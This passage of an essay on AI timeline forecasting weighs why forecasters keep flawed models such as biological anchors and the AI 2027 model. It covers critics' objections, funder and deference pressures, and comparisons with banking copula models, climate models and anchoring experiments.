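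Policymakers also need conditional forecasts, such as how much later an Automated Coder would arrive if governments limited computing power. Researchers can score these directly only if the condition comes true. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions, and the AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now experimenting with a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

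de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks the AIs' main advantage is speed. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take him a week, and it can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed analysis. This helps least when there are few past cases to count.

These systems have been weak at forecasting AI progress. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so in September. Part of the reason may be that the systems expect too little change. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard instructions, that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sensible advice for a tournament in which two thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolve to no, but it encourages bots to underestimate AI progress,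 as superforecasters already have.

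## What reasons do forecasters give for keeping models they doubt?

No other method has a clearly better record on AI, which is a reason to keep a flawed model but not to act on its forecasts. Forecasters who admit their models' faults have also given more specific defences, which support different uses of a forecast.

### Setting limits instead of naming a date

Holden Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms of biological anchors. He writes that the method "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, and that they almost certainly won't. It treats computing power as the only major obstacle, although a lack of suitable training data could delay AI for decades. A breakthrough could also make most of the computation unnecessary. He contrasts the method with climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature and so to give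 a best guess.

He keeps the method because he thinks it limits which probabilities are reasonable:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33–90% |

On Cotra's assumptions, by 2060 developers could afford almost any training run they might need and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. By 2100 they could afford to repeat all the computation of animal evolution. Cotra argued that once one route to transformative AI becomes affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken it or a cheaper one.

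Karnofsky calls this a "soft upper bound" on the date of transformative AI. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he says it is meant for people who assume that transformative AI is nowhere close. It gives people who expect AI sooner on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

The bound has remained useful for that purpose. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasts in early 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that most people who gave later dates expected current methods to fail. Anyone who switched from "not this century" to Karnofsky's numbers in 2021 moved in the right direction.

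Yudkowsky objected that affordable computation sets no limit unless somebody knows how to turn it into intelligence. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled to brain size would stall at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something not far from GPT could work. Models built with methods descended from GPT-4's have since gone well beyond it, so the evidence favours Karnofsky.

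The bound was also very loose. The evolution anchor, at 10⁴¹ FLOP, is 18 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. If effective compute kept growing at the 10.7-fold annual rate that Epoch AI measured, developers would reach that level in about 2037 instead of 2100. They probably can't sustain that rate, because doing so would take thousands of times more physical computation than the level at which Crox expects energy supply to become a barrier. The evolution anchor also may not be a true maximum. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* notes that it omits the computation needed to simulate the environment in which the animals evolved. Cotra thought this would probably be the smaller part of the total but wasn't confident.

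A forecast gives a reliable latest date for transformative AI only if its inputs underestimate progress. Cotra's did, but partly by accident, because she had meant her rate of algorithmic progress as a best guess. Her report also included a deliberately cautious version. According to Karnofsky's *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, this version assumed slower hardware progress and only four more orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, and it still gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. It is better evidence for a latest date than the main forecast because its conclusion holds even with pessimistic inputs.

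The limit on early dates has held up much worse. In November 2025, three *AI 2027* authors and two of their critics published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The three authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything. All three therefore gave more than a 50% chance by 2036, a view Karnofsky had found hard to sympathise with.

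Karnofsky wrote that his case against earlier dates rested mainly on a lack of strong arguments for them and on a burden of proof. For the same reason, he gave 50% for 2060, although he would be mildly surprised if AI hadn't arrived by then, which would normally mean 60–65%. His 50% limit for 2036 didn't come from the biological anchors, since a straight line between Cotra's 10% for 2031 and her 50% for 2052 gives only about 20% for that year.

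Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical median forecast of early 2026. An early arrival wouldn't by itself prove the model wrong, because outcomes with a 10% chance sometimes happen, but much of the miss comes from the mistake about algorithms. The model therefore worked as a rough latest date but not as an earliest date, which is what people need when deciding how urgently to prepare.

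### Publishing the least bad model

Replying to titotal in mid-2025, Eli Lifland called the *AI 2027* model the "least bad" timelines model available and challenged others to do better. He thought that publishing it showed readers where the forecast came from and gave other researchers something to improve. He also defended including influences for which there was little data, such as AI's effect on AI research. Leaving out such an influence amounts to assuming that its effect is zero.

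The argument about openness is well supported. titotal could find the bug only because the team had published its code, and nobody could have checked an intuition in the same way. Published inputs also let outsiders see why a forecast date has moved, as when the AI Futures Project cut its median estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in April 2026.

But the timelines model got little early scrutiny. Lifland estimated that it had received about 5% as much effort as the *AI 2027* story. The team sent it to the people who reviewed later drafts of the story, but almost none of them looked at it, and nobody raised titotal's criticisms before publication. titotal had planned to ignore the forecast but decided to critique it after a video about it drew millions of views.

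The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as support for his view that warnings about AI need traditional peer review. Mowshowitz disagreed in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025), arguing that titotal's critique was the peer review and that the system had worked. The critique did find errors that private reviewers had missed. But if critics check a model because it is famous, they do so only after many people have seen its conclusion, and they may never check an obscure one.

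The "least bad" model may still be too poor for a particular decision, and it isn't clear that this model was the least bad. METR's straight line was already available, and simple methods have competed well with complex ones in other fields. When the AI Futures Project's larger model failed in November 2026, the team turned to simple extrapolations.

### The cost of waiting

Michelle Ma, who works on AI governance, defends acting on such models in *The practical value of flawed models* (2025). Ma agrees with much of titotal's technical critique and had set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the *AI 2027* code. But Ma sees a catch-22. People need good models to know whether AI may arrive soon, but if it may, they could run out of time to act while building and testing them. Ma adds that doing nothing is also a bet, on the unstated forecast that ordinary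 plans will keep working.

Mowshowitz similarly argues that "you don't get to punt the decisions". He thinks that people should share their probabilities and reasons, and that titotal was holding *AI 2027* to the standards of a physics model.

The recent record supports Ma's point about waiting. Someone who distrusted the *AI 2027* forecast in April 2025 could have waited for the rebuilt model that December, which had fewer errors and gave a later date. But by November 2026, most of the team's methods pointed to AI taking over AI research in 2027, so waiting for the better model would have moved this person further from the team's present view. This is only one case, and the team's present view may also be wrong.

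Ma also doubts that plans robust to every timeline exist in AI governance. Someone who expects AI within a few years might go into state policy or work with the current administration. Someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise at a federal institution. Trying to do both could mean doing both badly, so the best choice may be to commit fully to one. Ignoring the cost of lost credibility, the rule for choosing is:

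**plan for an early date if p × S > (1 − p) × L**

Here p is the probability that AI arrives early, S is the benefit of the early plan if it does, and L is the benefit of the late plan if it doesn't. If S is three times L, the early plan is better whenever p is above 25%. To be useful here, a model has to place p correctly above or below 25%, but it doesn't have to distinguish 2027 from 2029.

The *AI 2027* corrections show when a model's errors affect a decision. They lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Someone who would change plans if the chance was above 25% would have chosen the same plan before and after the corrections, but with a threshold of 40%, the errors would have led to the wrong choice.

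Many decisions aren't that close. In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord considers whether to write a book. He thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect and gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Kokotajlo's median, for a somewhat different milestone, was 2030, which would leave the book with perhaps 45%. Suppose the book would be worth three times as much as the author's next-best project if transformative AI didn't arrive first, and that the other project has its effect immediately. The book is then still the better choice on either forecast (2.4 or 1.35 times as valuable).

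Ord also recommends dividing the work among people, so that some prepare for early dates and others for late ones. That weakens Ma's argument for committing fully to one plan, which is strongest when each extra bit of effort on the better plan adds the same benefit. One person's effort rarely changes how much further effort helps, but a whole field is more likely to run into diminishing returns, and then it should spread its work across plans.

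Some policies seem sensible no matter when advanced AI arrives. In Asterisk, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies, agreed with the *AI 2027* team on several. Both groups want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and more alignment research. They also think governments should watch for AI companies secretly automating their own research, and that current AI shouldn't control critical systems.

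Their list doesn't include pausing or slowing AI development. Lifland's team called slowing down extremely urgent if AI is about to take over AI research in 2027, while Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on development. So some robust policies do exist, although Ma suggested there may be none. Ma's doubt does hold for some of the most costly and disputed policies, where the date matters most.

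### Doubt doesn't mean safety

Scott Alexander defends fallible forecasts against critics who, he says, point out that a model could be wrong and then act as if AI were far away. He calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. A model can be wrong in either direction, so showing that it is unreliable doesn't show that AI will arrive late.

Suppose a forecaster's prediction for when AI will arrive is a bell curve centered 20 years from now, with a standard deviation of five years. The chance that it arrives within ten years is then about 2.3%. If the forecaster loses some trust in the model and widens the standard deviation to ten years, but keeps the same central date, that chance rises to about 16%, seven times as high.

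Doubting a model raises the chance that AI takes more than 30 years as much as it raises the chance that AI arrives early. Doubt therefore gives people a reason to prepare for more possibilities, but no reason to favour early dates over late ones. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests treating such forecasts "lightly, as small updates" that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty. This gives a forecast much less weight than choosing a career or a national policy by a model's median would.

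### titotal's objection

titotal has no objection to toy models as intellectual exercises, or to science fiction about the future. The objection is to presenting a toy model as rigorous research, attaching it to a compelling story and promoting both to a mass audience. titotal objects most of all to people basing life decisions on the result. In physics, a model needs either strong theoretical reasons behind it or a good match with existing data before anyone relies on it, and titotal thinks the *AI 2027* model had neither.

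titotal doesn't commit Alexander's fallacy. *AI 2027* showed very wide ranges of dates, and titotal thinks they should have been wider still. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal also warns against a naive extrapolation that would be reassuring. A trend in deaths caused by AI would probably imply almost no risk of extinction, but it would describe today's AI rather than the future systems that worry people. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, expecting it to be shaky too and to make people overconfident. The advice was instead to choose plans that can survive extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would be disastrous if the forecast is badly wrong.

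Ma replies that AI forecasting will never be as rigorous as physics, and that the decisions people seem to make are reasonable hedges, such as moving into AI safety work, saving more, or delaying a PhD, a house purchase or having children. Ma says none of these does irreversible damage if AI arrives late. That is true of extra savings, but delaying children for several years can leave some people unable to have them. titotal's test, which is based on what each person would lose if the forecast failed, works better here than a general verdict on whether the model is good enough.

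### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argue that a government restricting people's freedom must be able to justify its reasons to the public. A company or a private person can act on a hunch, but a state that bans the open release of AI models, for example, places a heavy burden on people who may reasonably reject the forecast behind the ban.

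Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to reason from a well-tested theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency of impacts varies with their energy, so they can estimate the risk from impacts larger than any they have observed. AI has no comparable theory, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the assumptions behind brain-based estimates of computation "far more tenuous". The third is personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a high estimate from an AI expert (12%) and a low one from a superforecaster differed by at least a factor of 100.

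A good record on other questions can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Under a standard logarithmic scoring rule, it takes roughly 1/ε⁴ questions to tell reliably from their scores that the other is better, where ε is that minimum. When ε is 1%, that is about a hundred million questions. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate rare risks without anyone noticing.

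This argument is weaker against timelines than against extinction probabilities. Many forecasters give the Automated Coder a substantial chance of arriving within a few years, so it isn't a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. The same is true of forecasts of METR's time horizon. But predicting a date for dangerous AI also requires choosing a threshold by judgement, and their objection applies in full to that choice.

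One reader of the essay replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but they have no better method for estimating that. They anticipate this objection by arguing that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make unrestricted development any safer.

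Their own view of AI also depends on long-range forecasts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe moving away from writing about AI's present and near-term effects. In the joint statement two months later, they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Both sides also predicted there that AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. In September 2026, an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, which at least comes close to independent discovery. People without a timeline model still make predictions, and these are harder to check when their inputs aren't explicit.

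Others dispute the remedy in their replies. Hickman (2024) argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. She works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, so she has a professional interest in the answer. Lohn (2026) accepts in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but says analysts can express uncertainty in ways other than a probability.

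Narayanan and Kapoor want each forecast to come with a clear account of its method and evidence, so that policymakers can judge whether it meets their standard. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing. Lifland's case for publishing models is an answer to that demand. A documented model meets it better than a survey median alone, though it can't make up for missing evidence.

### When a model only adds authority

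Yudkowsky thought that admitting a model's flaws could make the problem worse. In a passage quoted by the commenter Raymond D, he argued that a long, careful report full of alternative calculations will lead readers to "give more authority to the whole thing". Cotra's report was 169 pages long, and Alexander noted in *Biological Anchors* that it would probably affect millions of dollars in funding. Cotra put real work into the report, but little of it went into algorithmic progress.

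Numbers can also mislead people who use them without a model. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts expressing vague fears as precise-looking probabilities, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15%.

A flawed model is most likely to beat intuition when its main inputs are measurements and the forecast doesn't extend far beyond the data. In spring 2026, for instance, extending the recent trend in time horizons would have beaten the expert panel's forecast. The trend is much less useful for predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive, because the forecaster has to guess what time horizon it would require and whether the growth rate will change.

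When guesses like these determine the date, the model mostly records its maker's opinion, which can still be useful. A commenter on Ma's essay who had spent more than a decade in technology forecasting ranked *AI 2027* in the top 1% of such reports, but said that these reports are usually valuable for exploring how different assumptions change the outcome, and that people who simply believe the conclusion tend to regret it.

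Readers can easily mistake a model used to check a forecast for the source of that forecast, as the history of *AI 2027* shows. Kokotajlo says the team first chose 2027 because it was then his median, which he based on general arguments and a crude early model. Fuller modelling and new evidence later moved his median to 2028. The team kept the story's date because rewriting it would have taken a long time and 2027 still seemed plausible, and they noted in a footnote that their medians were somewhat later. The fuller modelling helped change Kokotajlo's mind, but it served mainly as a check on a date the team had already chosen.

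Lifland agreed that readers could have got the wrong impression, because the write-up didn't make it prominent that the forecast depended on many judgement calls. He was reluctant to add a warning because he feared that people outside the field would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning.

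## What organisational and psychological pressures keep the models in use?

Lifland's worry about motivated reasoning suggests that forecasters may keep using a model for reasons they rarely give as justification. A funder may prefer the model's answer, or colleagues may already have built their work around it. Researchers have documented similar pressures in banking and in laboratory experiments, but the evidence about AI forecasters is mostly people's recollections.

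### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy funded research on AI timelines and also people whose work depended on the answer. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that around 2020 the organisation thought AI was about 30 years away and put the chance of total ruin at 10% or less. He claimed that these beliefs controlled its grants and that it promoted them at the expense of better ones, and he asked insiders to refute him. He recalled staff telling him that the outlook in Cotra's report, and in one by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5%, would decide whether his own institute, MIRI, got money.

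Yudkowsky called the staff earnest, but thought they had underestimated how hard it is to keep "what plays well with our funders and friends" from influencing their beliefs.

The longest set of answers is in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. A researcher who had worked at CHAI, an academic group that Open Philanthropy funded, accepted the two figures as a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's views around 2020. But the researcher didn't remember Open Philanthropy trying to promote them, and thought it published reports so that others could examine the reasoning. According to the researcher, only the biological anchors report gave a median of about 30 years, while another report gave a significantly later date and Davidson's gave a significantly earlier one.

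Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work from 2016 to 2022, denied that a late median forecast had led to complacent grants. He had thought a 10–50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action, and said he had spent significant time considering what the organisation should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031, and conceded that his old forecast might count as a bad one, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

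Karnofsky was describing his own conduct, but a document from 2016 supports him. In it he wrote that his belief in at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was important to how highly Open Philanthropy ranked AI risk. Yudkowsky had already said that such statements wouldn't satisfy him. He compared them to an announcement by an expert aboard a sinking ship that it has a 10% chance of sinking within a week, made while someone else is trying to get passengers into the lifeboats. He was objecting to how urgently Open Philanthropy spoke, and Karnofsky's evidence about grants doesn't address that.

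It is harder to establish whether social pressure shaped the forecasts themselves. The CHAI researcher once asked an Open Philanthropy staff member for an opinion, and the person refused to give one so that grantees wouldn't adapt their views to it. The researcher still saw a good deal of deference to Open Philanthropy, but attributed it more to the organisation's reputation for good thinking than to its money.

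Other recollections describe concern for appearances. One commenter attended a confidential 2018 talk by people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but wanted this kept private because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and miss the warning about risk. Another said that Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, and had chosen the lowest figure partly because of the signal it would send. Both accounts suggest pressure on what people said or funded in public, but neither shows that anyone changed a forecast.

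Yudkowsky cited, among other evidence, a contest in which Open Philanthropy paid for critiques of its views on AI. He said all the prize money went to people arguing for later dates and lower risk, and that this showed other researchers which disagreements were welcome. Open Philanthropy had warned readers not to treat the winning entries as its "settled institutional tastes".

Yudkowsky also suspected that superforecasters had given low estimates because they sensed what Open Philanthropy wanted. A commenter pointed out that their forecasts were far more conservative than Open Philanthropy's own. Cotra had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025, while superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. If they had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, their forecasts should have been closer to Cotra's. Open Philanthropy says it gave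 no funding specifically for that tournament, although it later recommended $6.3 million for the institute that ran it. Yudkowsky conceded that he should give more weight to the possibility that the superforecasters had made honest but bad forecasts.

The timing also counts against the strongest form of his theory, that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made early dates respectable. Davidson published his faster model two months after the release, but an engineer who worked on it said the basic model existed by December 2021 and the report was nearly final before ChatGPT appeared. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 before the release.

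Private views varied widely too. In replies to Yudkowsky on another forum, Toby Ord described an exercise he ran in 2017 with staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people drew their probability curves for human-level AI without seeing anyone else's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI to arrive sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report.

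Any pressure towards moderate dates didn't make everyone privately agree on them, but it could have affected which dates people were willing to defend in public. Nobody has measured that effect. Such pressure is also hard to test for from outside, because a modeller can respond to it by adjusting any of many inputs and may not notice doing so.

### Adjusting inputs and following colleagues

Some modellers have described making these adjustments. Cotra raised her lifetime anchor because the original figure seemed too low. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo said he had changed each input in her spreadsheet to what he thought was right and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, people probably start with an intuition and choose inputs to match. Kokotajlo thought using the model had changed his intuitions, but he wasn't sure. He agreed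 that people tend to fit models to their intuitions and said he embraced this, because a model helps him express and refine what he already thinks.

Colleagues can directly influence the inputs to a forecaster's model. Kokotajlo lengthened his doubling time for coding uplift out of respect for his colleagues' impressions, which pushed back his date for the Automated Coder by six months. Those impressions were evidence, and he said openly that he was using them, so this social influence wasn't necessarily a mistake.

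Deferring to other people's timelines becomes a problem when the deference is hidden. Clarke (2022) suspected in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that most people who quote a timeline haven't worked one out themselves, and that the field's knowledge may come from about ten people. If so, a forecaster who hears the same date from several friends may count one opinion several times.

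The cost is easy to calculate. If n forecasts each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, their average has a typical error of:

**error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)**

Averaging ten people's forecasts helps little if their errors are strongly correlated. Suppose each person is typically wrong by ten years. Averaging reduces the typical error to 3.2 years if their errors are independent, but only to 9.1 years if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

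An October 2022 survey of 91 users of two forums gives some direct evidence of deference on AI timelines. Asked whom they deferred to most, respondents most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else (Clarke 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*). Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the researcher Paul Christiano came next. Anyone could answer, so the sample may not represent even those forums. The result may also understate deference, since people like to think they have made up their own minds. Cotra's prominence is still striking, given her own warnings about her numbers.

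A precise date can also attract attention. Kokotajlo originally favoured the title "What 2027 looks like" for *AI 2027*, but discussions persuaded him that the title should be short and include "27". Yudkowsky thought the chosen title sacrificed later credibility for a short-term gain. Another commenter thought the alternatives would have attracted less attention, though nobody has tested either claim.

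### A formula that bankers disliked and kept

Banking offers a much better-documented case. In the 2000s, banks sold securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), each backed by a pool of debts such as company bonds. Investors bought slices, or tranches, of the pool. The lowest tranche took the first losses, and the highest lost money only if many borrowers defaulted.

The value of the top tranche therefore depends on how likely borrowers are to default together. Suppose a pool has 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 20 default. The chance of a loss is less than one in a million if defaults are independent, but 5% if all the borrowers always default together. Banks used a family of models called Gaussian copulas to estimate the probability of different losses on such pools (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014, *The Formula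 That Killed Wall Street*).

*A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), a sociological study, draws on 114 interviews, including 29 with quants, the specialists who build financial models. Eight of the interviews with quants took place before the credit crisis of 2007. Five of those quants gave an opinion of the model the paper examines, and four were critical, including some who had made important contributions to it.

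The quants' main objection was that the model was inconsistent. It treats correlation as a property of the pool, so a single correlation figure should price every tranche correctly, but they always had to use a higher figure for the top tranche than for the middle ones. One interviewee called the model "fundamentally flawed" and agreed with people who described it as an elaborate way of filling gaps between known prices.

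Until about 2005 the quants lacked a good alternative. Later they had several, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that had switched. They trace the model's survival to how banks worked:

- Traders at different banks used it to communicate. They could agree on an implied correlation overnight, for example, and convert it into a price the next morning.
- It helped traders get their bonuses. If a trader sold a ten-year deal for 100 and the bank valued it at 95, the trader wanted to count the profit of five that year instead of a tenth of it each year. Auditors were more willing to allow this if the valuation came from the standard model.
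- Risk controllers used the same model to judge whether a trade was properly hedged, meaning protected against price changes. A trader who used a better model could have looked reckless.

J.P. Morgan's quants developed the version of the model that became standard, but the bank started using it for its own valuations only about a year later, because by then everyone else was using it. One quant explained that even an excellent new model could lose money for years, since other banks would keep setting prices with the old one.

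The model also stayed in use after the crisis. Quants had assumed that creditors always recover 40% of what a bankrupt company owes. When they instead let recoveries fall in a bad economy, the model fit market prices again on most days. By then the market had shrunk, and repairing a familiar model was cheaper than replacing it.

MacKenzie and Spears don't blame the crisis on bankers who believed the formula. The desks they studied lost a lot of money, but not enough to destroy a global bank. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and AIG lost far more, about $115 billion in total, on CDOs backed by mortgage securities. Credit-rating agencies had assessed these CDOs with only modest changes to the methods they used for company debt, and sellers knowingly designed products to get high ratings from the agencies' models.

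AI forecasting partly resembles this. METR's time horizon gives people who disagree a common unit, so Naam can express a disagreement with METR's chart as a factor of 33. This convenience plausibly helps keep the measure in use, but no one has systematically interviewed forecasters to find out.

AI forecasters seem to face much less pressure than banks to keep one particular model. They don't need an auditor's approval to change models, and they wouldn't lose money by using a better model just because others used the old one. The AI Futures Project changed its models three times between December 2025 and November 2026 but kept extrapolating, and the pressures that kept banks using the copula don't explain why. Rules that refer to a trend may be harder to change. For example, Anthropic's policy of comparing current progress with its past pace gives the company a reason to keep fitting that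 trend even if its staff come to doubt it.

### When an institution needs a number

The economist Robert Pindyck has described a similar problem in climate policy. Governments that want to tax or regulate carbon dioxide need an estimate of the damage each extra tonne does, called the social cost of carbon. The US government based its estimates on three integrated assessment models, which combine simplified models of the climate and the economy. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, calls such models close to useless for this purpose.

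His main example is the formula for how much warming reduces economic output. In one well-known model it is:

**share of output that remains = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)**

T is the rise in temperature, and π₁ and π₂ set how fast the damage grows. Pindyck says that neither theory nor data supports this shape, and that a modeller could just as well use T³ instead of T². If π₁ is zero and π₂ is chosen in each version so that two degrees of warming reduces output by 1%, then six degrees reduces it by about 8% in the squared version and about 21% in the cubed version. Like the four curves fitted to METR's data, the two versions agree where there is some experience but diverge where policymakers most need an answer.

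Some modellers deal with the uncertainty by running the model thousands of times with randomly chosen inputs. Pindyck argues that this adds nothing if they made up the ranges for those inputs. He thinks the models let people reach almost any result they want and then give it a "veneer of scientific legitimacy". He compares them to the *Limits to Growth* models of the 1970s, which predicted economic decline as natural resources ran out. In his view, the public trusted those models partly because running them required a computer.

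Defenders of the models answer that decisions about carbon can't wait for a perfect model, and that experts asked for an opinion would rely on models in their heads that nobody else could inspect. John Weyant, who works on such models, argues that much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in science and economics, so it would remain without the models. Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* accepts that Pindyck's critique is important but disagrees with some of his conclusions. It adds that opponents of climate policy have misused those conclusions, often by quoting the opening of his earlier paper, *Climate Change Policy*, where he says the models tell us "very little". Pindyck himself thinks the possibility of a catastrophe is the main reason for strict limits on emissions.

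Pindyck's criticism best fits AI models with many guessed inputs. The AI Futures Project has been more open than the climate modellers he describes, because it says which inputs are intuitive guesses. But its readers may still trust a simulated date more than they would trust the same guesses in a list.

An institution can need numbers so much that it keeps using forecasts it knows are bad. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave an example in his 1992 essay *I Know a Hawk from a Handsaw*. During the Second World War, he served in a US military weather unit whose forecasters predicted conditions a month ahead. Statisticians in the unit checked the predictions and found them no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop. According to Arrow, the reply was that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning.

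This is one man's recollection half a century later, and it doesn't explain what the general gained. Perhaps a shared assumption helps different units make compatible plans, even if it is wrong. A funder or an AI company could want a timeline for the same reason. That use is harmless only if the plan would still work if the forecast were wrong, and the forecast itself doesn't help them choose between plans.

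### Trust at one remove

People who use a model may doubt it less than the people who built it. MacKenzie proposed this in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. Engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how they had got them and had moderate doubts. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the figures had the fewest doubts. Outsiders, including supporters of rival weapons, had the most. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, after the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

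People who work closely with a model don't always distrust it. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen studied climate modellers in the 1990s and argued in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) that they could become too attached to their own models to see the weaknesses. Some scientists who worked with observations were more critical.

Reactions to Cotra's report only partly fit the trough. Kokotajlo, who used the report but didn't write it, called it the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines. According to the LessWrong discussion, he compared its framework to real climate models and thought everyone should derive their timelines from some version of it, but he trusted its structure more than its numbers. Karnofsky, also a user, stressed that the method was unlike a climate model. The trough may be deeper among people who saw only the headline date of 2050, but nobody has asked them how reliable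 they thought it was.

### Numbers that stick

Psychologists have found that a number can influence people's later estimates even when they have no reason to think it relevant. This effect is called anchoring and is unrelated to biological anchors. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw 10, and 45 for people who saw 65. The difference between the medians was just over a third of the difference between the anchors. Paying people for accuracy didn't shrink the effect.

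Expertise may not stop people from anchoring on an arbitrary number. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and roll dice loaded to give a total of 3 or 9. The participants said whether the sentence should be longer or shorter than that many months, then chose a sentence. Those who rolled a 3 chose about five months on average, and those who rolled a 9 chose about eight.

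How well anchoring replicates depends on the kind of anchor. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four effects appeared, and each was larger than one standard deviation. But the anchors were true statements, such as that Chicago has more than 200,000 people or that it has fewer than five million, so participants could reasonably treat them as hints.

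The evidence that obviously random numbers influence people is weaker, at least when people are valuing goods. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that students whose social security numbers had high final digits bid two to three and a half times as much for wine, chocolates and other items as students with low ones. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects in similar experiments. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) tested an obviously random price for a bottle of wine in a large sample and found no clear effect.

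Published AI timelines contain some information, so they are closer to the Chicago hints than to a random price. A forecaster who moves towards 2050 after reading Cotra may be anchoring or learning, and an observer can't tell which. Lifland's case is ambiguous in the same way, because he had seen the simple model's date before choosing inputs for the larger one.

There is better evidence for a related effect, that forecasts change with the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about full automation of every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The definitions differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain a 69-year gap. The gap shows that AI researchers'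 dates can be unstable, but not that earlier numbers anchor them.

### How to find out

An experiment or a set of interviews could test each of these explanations among AI forecasters.

| Possible pressure | Evidence so far | Study that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing funders | Conflicting recollections | Randomly ask grantees for either signed or anonymous forecasts |
| Deference | Clarke's survey and a few admissions | Collect forecasts, then show a prominent one to a random half of the group |
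| Choosing inputs to suit a date | Modellers' own accounts | Have modellers fix their inputs before they see the result, then record every later change |
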